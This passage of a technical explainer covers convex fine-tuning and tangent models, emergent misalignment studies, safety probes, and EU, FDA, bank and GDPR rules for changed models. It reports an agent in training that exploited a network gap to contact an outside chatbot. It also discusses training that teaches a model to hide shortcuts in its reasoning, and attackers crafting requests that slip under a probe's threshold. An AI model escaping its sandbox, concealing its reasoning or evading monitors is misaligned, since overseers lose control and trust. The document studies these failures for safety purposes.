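COALA at least matches DPO here, but each score is based on only about twenty questions per judge. Results on another benchmark, MT-Bench, are mixed. After training on the tutoring data, Mistral scored 8.1 out of 10 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 6.9 with COALA. DPO lowered Llama's score on UltraFeedback from 5.0 to 3.9, which suggests that the DPO baseline was poorly tuned. In a blind survey, 107 people chose COALA's answers 39% of the time on tutoring questions and DPO's 29% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. On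 film reviews, the shares were 43% and 25%.

COALA's clearest benefit is that it takes less computing power to train. For Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 17.6% of DPO's training compute and ran on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card, while the baselines ran on 40-gigabyte data-center cards. The compute figures appear to exclude the supervised stage, and including it for both methods raises COALA's share to about 36%. COALA also needs extra computation to score candidates whenever it generates text.

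The convex part's performance depends on the frozen features. Using Llama's activations, the classifier from step 3 was right on 90% of film reviews, 71% of tutoring answers and 58% of UltraFeedback answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that the method performs poorly when the features don't encode the relevant distinction. They did not test refusal or harmlessness, so COALA shows that convex preference training can work, but not that it makes a model safer.

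### Why reinforcement learning breaks the guarantee

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average reward,

Σ P(y) R(y),

summed over all possible answers y, where P(y) is the current model's probability of giving y and R(y) is its reward. The weights determine which answers the model produces and therefore which data it trains on. There is no fixed dataset for a developer to declare.

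The average reward can have several local optima even in a tangent model with a ridge penalty. Take a single weight u and three possible answers with logits u, 0 and −u and rewards 1, 0 and 0.8. With λ = 0.01, the penalized objective has one optimum near u = 3.3, where the average reward is 0.97, and another near u = −3.1, where it is 0.77. Exact gradient steps from u = 0 lead to the better optimum. In practice, training uses only a sample of answers, and if the third answer comes up often in the first few batches, u can fall below −0.35. From there the gradient leads to the worse optimum. A gradient test can't distinguish the two optima because the gradient is zero at both.

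A developer could make each round of training convex by freezing a batch of answers and their scores, fitting the tangent model to them with a convex loss, and then sampling again. Each round would have a unique optimum for its batch. But the next batch would depend on that optimum and on random sampling, so two developers with different seeds would soon have different data. A reviewer would need every batch and have to check every round, which removes the main advantage of convex training, that only the endpoint needs checking. Feng and Pilanci leave the extension of COALA to reinforcement learning to future work.

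### Narrow training with broad effects

Even supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset can change conduct that the dataset never mentions. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmful examples undo a model's safety training and that harmless ones can weaken it too, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 math problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 1.24 to 3.42, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. When Llama was fine-tuned on the same problems with LoRA, its average was 1.10. The effect of a harmless dataset therefore depends heavily on the starting model, which in a convex design is the tangent point.

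In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give violent or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

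Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a ten-point scale. Only two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three did with one seed but not the other. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code:

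| Model | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Other training data have stronger effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects. These rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a single percentage describes their behavior poorly.

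### How small an update is enough

Several experiments suggest that emergent misalignment does not require large, non-linear changes to the network, which makes it more relevant to convex fine-tuning. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause it. Such an adapter adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations at each token. In another model, fine-tuned on different data with 336 adapters, removing one direction from the activations cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector optimized to produce harmful code on one example also leads to harmful answers on other prompts.

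Adding a fixed vector inside a network does not linearize the network. The later layers still respond non-linearly, whereas a tangent model's logits change in proportion to u. The evidence for a simple direction is also mixed. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, LoRA in one layer produced the effect, but a steering vector derived from that adapter only partly reproduced it. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, misalignment peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, while task performance kept improving with rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

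*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closest to a first-order test. It compares how far the first training step shifts a model towards broadly misaligned answers with the shift later in training. Across groups of questions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Since the first step depends only on gradients at the starting weights, a tangent model would contain the same information. But the correlation mostly reflects which groups of questions are easy to shift at all, and training on the same insecure code presented as educational also shifted the model in the misaligned direction on average.

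No published study appears to test a tangent model on refusal, harmlessness or emergent misalignment. The closest work adds and subtracts weight changes. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) used ordinary fine-tuning to train GPT-2 Medium on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. This left 1.8% of the model's outputs toxic, compared with 4.2% for a random change. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) uses tangent models to combine and edit tasks more cleanly. *UniDetox* (2025) uses a first-order approximation only to explain why its detoxifying training text works. A direct test would train a tangent model and an ordinary one on the same reckless medical advice, then compare their answers to unrelated questions.

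### Repeatable and traceable, but not harmless

If a linear update can produce misalignment, training with a unique optimum would produce it in every converged run on the same data, so one safety evaluation would cover all of those runs. With ordinary fine-tuning, a developer who tests Llama-3.1-70B after one run may find no significant misalignment, while a customer who repeats the training with another seed gets a misaligned model.

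The developer could also trace a change in behavior to specific training examples. At the optimum of a tangent model, the change in any logit is a sum of contributions from the training examples. Suppose the model refuses a request with 88% probability because refusal has a logit advantage of 2. If fine-tuning lowers that advantage by 3, the probability of refusal falls to 27%, and the developer can list the examples that contributed most to the change. This would help the developer find harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, which evade content filters, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). For an ordinary network, tracing requires a computationally intensive method such as MAGIC. But the developer has to know which request to examine, and the sum explains only one token at a time.

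Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how training that looks safe can make a model less safe. They assume that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions in weight space. The first gradient may avoid these directions entirely, but the curvature of the loss can later bend the training path into them. Their experiments support the existence of such directions, but they did not measure the bending because doing so takes too much computation.

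A tangent model removes only part of this effect, because its features are fixed but its loss is still curved. Consider two training examples with gradient features (1, 1) and (2, −2) and targets 2 and 1, and suppose that safety depends on the second weight. The first gradient step from zero moves the weights in the direction (4, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. At the optimum with λ = 1, the weights are (0.89, 0.44), so the second weight has changed. A developer therefore can't establish that a dataset is safe by inspecting the first step, even with a convex objective. But they can compute the optimum and measure how far the weights move in the sensitive directions before deploying the model.

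Training to convergence may be harmful. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules but found no better-behaved solution with an equally low loss. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss than one that misbehaves only on the training topic. If the same holds for tangent models, the unique optimum will tend to be the broadly misaligned one.

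One way to counter this without giving up convexity is to strengthen the ridge penalty, which limits a linear model in much the same way as early stopping. For directions with little curvature, t gradient steps of size η have about the same effect as a penalty of 1/(ηt), so stopping after 8 steps instead of 40 corresponds to a penalty five times as strong. This may not always work, since Schreiber and Goldstein's models trained on medical advice became misaligned before they had learned much of the task.

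The other way to keep the effects of fine-tuning narrow is to penalize changes in behavior outside the training topic. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the loss produces a model that is misaligned only on that topic. In a tangent model, such a penalty is convex if it uses a fixed set of texts and averages over the original model's probabilities. The optimum would remain unique, but developers would have to choose texts that cover the behavior they want to preserve.

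### When the objective is wrong

A unique optimum does not protect against a mistaken objective. If a developer means to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, a bug might instead apply the penalty to what the model writes about shortcuts in its reasoning. Training can then lower the loss by making the model stop mentioning shortcuts while it still takes them. Because the error is in the objective rather than the optimizer, a convex solver would only fit the mistaken penalty more exactly.

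For a convex objective, a gradient test could catch one version of this mistake. If the developer declares the intended loss but the code contains another, the gradient of the declared loss will generally not be zero at the final weights. If the developer copies the declaration from the faulty code, the model will pass the test. The test also cannot detect whether the intended penalty itself encourages concealment.

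### Guarding a frozen model

A more modest use of convexity is to train a separate classifier, often called a probe, to monitor the language model. The developer collects the model's activations from harmful and harmless conversations and fits a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. If the score for a new conversation exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends it to a person. Training the probe can't cause emergent misalignment in the language model, because the model's weights don't change.

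The guarantees are practical for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, which has only about 4,100 weights. Its Hessian takes up about 134 megabytes, compared with petabytes for a whole image network, so the developer can use Newton's method to reach the optimum almost to the limit of 64-bit precision. If the gradient's length is 10⁻¹⁰ and λ is 0.001, the weights are within 10⁻⁷ of the optimum. Removing a user's conversation takes one Newton step and leaves only a small error. The seed would not matter, whereas it did for the unsafe-prompt classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained.

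A probe's accuracy depends on what the frozen activations contain. The experiments with misalignment directions suggest that some relevant information is easy to extract linearly, but COALA's 58% accuracy on UltraFeedback suggests that other distinctions are harder to extract this way. A probe used for blocking also needs an absolute score, so COALA's rescaling would not work for that purpose. If the developer later fine-tunes the language model, its activations shift, and the old probe may miss what it used to catch even though the probe's weights are still optimal for the declared data.

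Attackers benefit from reproducibility too. Anyone with the declared data and the frozen model can rebuild the exact probe and search for harmful requests that score just below the threshold. The developer can limit this by showing the training data only to the auditor, but then the public has to trust the auditor's result.

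## What laws and review procedures require

Regulators and laboratory reviewers mostly want to know how a changed model performs, what the developer changed, and what the developer will do if something goes wrong. None of the main EU and US texts on such changes requires a convex loss or retraining that gives identical weights. A convex objective would make a few of their requirements easier to meet, mainly those about deletion and about changes planned in advance.

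### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's rules on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Examples in Recital 128 include a change of software architecture or of intended purpose.

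Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, covered them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, so a provider can plan for occasional rounds of fine-tuning too. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should mean that fewer systems need an assessment.

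For most high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself and keeps the evidence for the authorities. The evidence includes the main design choices, what the system optimizes for, and dated and signed test reports. An independent body does the assessment for some biometric systems and for many products that already need outside certification. That body can demand full access to the training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. If it also had the declared loss and tangent point, it could run a gradient test, but the Act doesn't require it to.

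The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical devices in more detail. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with its application to sell a device. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, discusses the final guidance, and the device consultancy StarFish Medical lists what the protocol has to cover:

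- Data: how the manufacturer will collect, label and separate new training, tuning and test data, and check them for bias.
- Retraining: which parts of the model can change, what triggers retraining, and how the manufacturer will justify changes to parameters or architecture.
- Testing: the study design, metrics, statistical tests and thresholds that decide whether the new version is safe to deploy.
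- Updates: how the manufacturer will deploy the new version, inform users and monitor its performance.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the update procedures should include rollback plans and state what triggers monitoring and how often it happens. A new version also needs a new device identifier, and its labeling should summarize the change and the evidence for it.

In one FDA example recounted by Healthcare Dive, an intensive-care system raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, provided tests show a significant reduction and no loss of sensitivity. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but an authorized plan has legal force. According to the FDA, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could respond with seizure or an injunction.

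### What a developer can promise before the data arrive

In such a plan, a manufacturer can specify the training procedure and the test thresholds, but not the new weights, because they depend on data that don't exist yet. Ordinary fine-tuning is compatible with specifying both the procedure and the thresholds.

A tangent model also allows a limit on how far its outputs can move. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the weight change at the optimum is never longer than

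‖r‖/(2√λ),

where r is the vector of targets. In a direction where the data add curvature c, the solution multiplies the targets by √c/(c + λ), and this factor is largest when c equals λ. In the three-example problem, ‖r‖ is 3 and λ is 1, so the limit is 1.5. The actual length is 1.29. On an input with gradient features (1, 1), the correction to the pretrained output therefore can't exceed 2.12 in either direction, whatever features the training examples have. A manufacturer that caps the size of the targets could write such a limit into its plan before collecting any data.

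The limit on the weight change is too loose at the penalties that Achille and colleagues used. If the loss is an average over examples, the root mean square of the targets replaces ‖r‖. When that root mean square is 1 and λ = 0.00001, the limit allows a weight change of length up to 158. A plan with measured performance thresholds would constrain the device far more tightly.

The seed causes a more practical problem because a manufacturer could retrain with different seeds until a model passes the final test. A manufacturer may train several versions and choose among them using what the FDA calls tuning data, but the test data must stay separate from training and generally come from other sites. Suppose a retrained model has only a 16% chance of passing the final test. If the manufacturer tries ten seeds and the results are independent, the probability that at least one model passes is over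 80%. Training to a unique optimum prevents this because every seed gives the same model, although the manufacturer could still vary λ. With an ordinary network, the protocol can prevent repeated attempts by fixing the seed or by allowing only one model to reach the final test.

A convex design can also make approval harder, because the thresholds concern performance. In the LQF tests on chest X-rays, for instance, only the ordinary network would have met a 5% error limit.

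### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Many developers fine-tune a general-purpose model that another company built. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how these developers can turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one by putting it to a new use. The AI Act then makes them responsible as the provider of the high-risk system.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models set out separate rules for who is the provider of the underlying model. According to the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*, the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule-of-thumb threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold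 is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Few fine-tuning projects come close to using a third of the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone fine-tuning all its weights would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. At 1,000 tokens per preference pair, one pass over the largest COALA dataset is about 76,000 times too small. Even if training a tangent model doubled or tripled the compute, it would still fall far below the threshold. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission expects only a few modifiers to become providers.

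Under the EU AI Act, companies that become providers by fine-tuning another company's general-purpose AI model must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data, but only for their own modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Training logs and dataset records are enough for this documentation. Fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model under these rules.

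Fine-tuning compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. Training a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment while using far less compute than the threshold. A regulator could still argue that such a change is significant under the main test, but would need evidence about the model's behavior.

### Bank models

On April 17, 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a handbook for examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not apply to generative or agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), KPMG reports that the regulators plan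 to ask for information on both kinds of AI.

A bank that fine-tunes a network to classify transactions is still within its scope. The bank should validate the model, generally before first use, by examining:

- conceptual soundness, including the choice of data, assumptions and design
- outcomes, by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened
- continuing performance as customers, products and markets change.

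People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. The evidence goes mainly to them and the bank's managers, and bank examiners may review it. The regulators say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A proof that training has a unique optimum could support a claim of conceptual soundness. But the guidance also accepts interpretability measures or comparisons with other models where a theoretical assessment is less practical, and a proof about training doesn't replace the comparison with real outcomes. The documentation standard is looser than in the 2011 text, which required documentation to let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked. The new text says only that adequate documentation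 helps with continuity and fixing problems.

Banks also have to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the data and code. A gradient test requires the training data, so a bank without it has to rely on performance tests or an auditor the vendor trusts.

### Review inside a laboratory

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. It requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

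Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily others can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others rerun recorded tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how the model tends to behave. These reruns don't require identical weights because they repeat the tasks, not the training. Before release, the company runs more tests and publishes the results, and outside testers also examine the most capable models.

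The evidence goes mainly to people inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a long-term goal.

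Many of these rules concern a model's behavior during training. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the job until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A guarantee about the final weights does not protect against such an incident, and reinforcement learning is not convex.

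### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring the removal of individual examples. Under Article 17, people can have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The company must act without undue delay and normally tell the person what it has done within a month, or within three for complex cases. It must be able to show a data protection authority that it has complied. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a method of unlearning or mention retrained weights.

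In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them through queries must be insignificant, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board also said that authorities should examine the developer's documentation, including tests against membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data.

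This standard differs from matching a retrained model. A fine-tuned network that never memorized the records might meet it without any unlearning. A tangent model could match its retrained counterpart exactly and still expose a deleted record to anyone who kept the old weights, as in the attacks by Bertran and colleagues on linear models. If the developer has published both versions, comparing them is arguably a means that people are reasonably likely to use.

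When a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed data, authorities can order the developer to erase that data from the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the Board's opinion allows them to order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. Reliable removal might therefore help a developer argue for a narrower order, though the opinion doesn't guarantee one.

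### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models outright. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo storage company, followed allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

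Such orders cover models developed even partly with the improper data, regardless of how much any example influenced the model. One Newton step might produce the same weights as retraining without that data, but the developer would have computed them from a model that the order requires it to destroy. It is safer to delete that model and train again on permitted data from a starting point that the improper data did not affect.

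A developer who uses ordinary fine-tuning can meet this demand if they know which datasets went into which models. If only the fine-tuning data were improper, the developer can delete the adapter and keep the base model. Complying is much harder if the developer has merged the adapter into other models or used its outputs to train them, and convexity doesn't help to find those models.

### Which demands need convexity

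| Demand | Closest technical property | How ordinary fine-tuning can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass preset thresholds (FDA) or a safety review (OpenAI) | Tested performance | Tests of the version to be released |
| Stay within planned changes (AI Act, FDA) | Tested performance | A fixed procedure and thresholds, without a simple limit on all outputs |
| Document data and design (AI Act, banks) | Repeatability, in a loose sense | Logs, settings and dataset records |
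| Restore an earlier version (FDA) | Removal of a whole update | Saved weights |
| Investigate unexpected results (banks, OpenAI) | Influence of examples | Further tests, or tracing at high cost |
| Erase one person's data (GDPR) | Removal | Retraining, which is difficult at large scale |
| Show that data can't be extracted (GDPR) | Tested resistance to attacks | Privacy attacks on the released model |
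| Destroy tainted models (FTC) | Removal of a whole model | Records of which data and models fed into which |

None of these requirements depends on a unique optimum. A unique optimum would be most useful to a reviewer who has access to the data and doubts the provider's account of the training. A European assessment body could be such a reviewer, but it could also replay an ordinary training run from the logs.

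Tracing an ordinary network's outputs to individual training examples is difficult mainly when a reviewer has many questions. After a serious incident, a developer may accept the compute that MAGIC needs for one query, but not the compute for thousands of disputed transactions. The laws and review procedures don't require such tracing, so a bank can usually investigate with outlier analysis and comparisons with other models instead.

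The difficulty of complying with erasure requests depends on how long retraining takes. If fine-tuning takes a day, a developer can collect a month's requests and retrain once, using about 3% of the month's machine time, although an authority might consider some requests too urgent to wait. If fine-tuning takes three weeks, monthly retraining would occupy the hardware most of the time. Fast removal would be most valuable for models that take weeks to fine-tune, but the published tangent models are far smaller than these.
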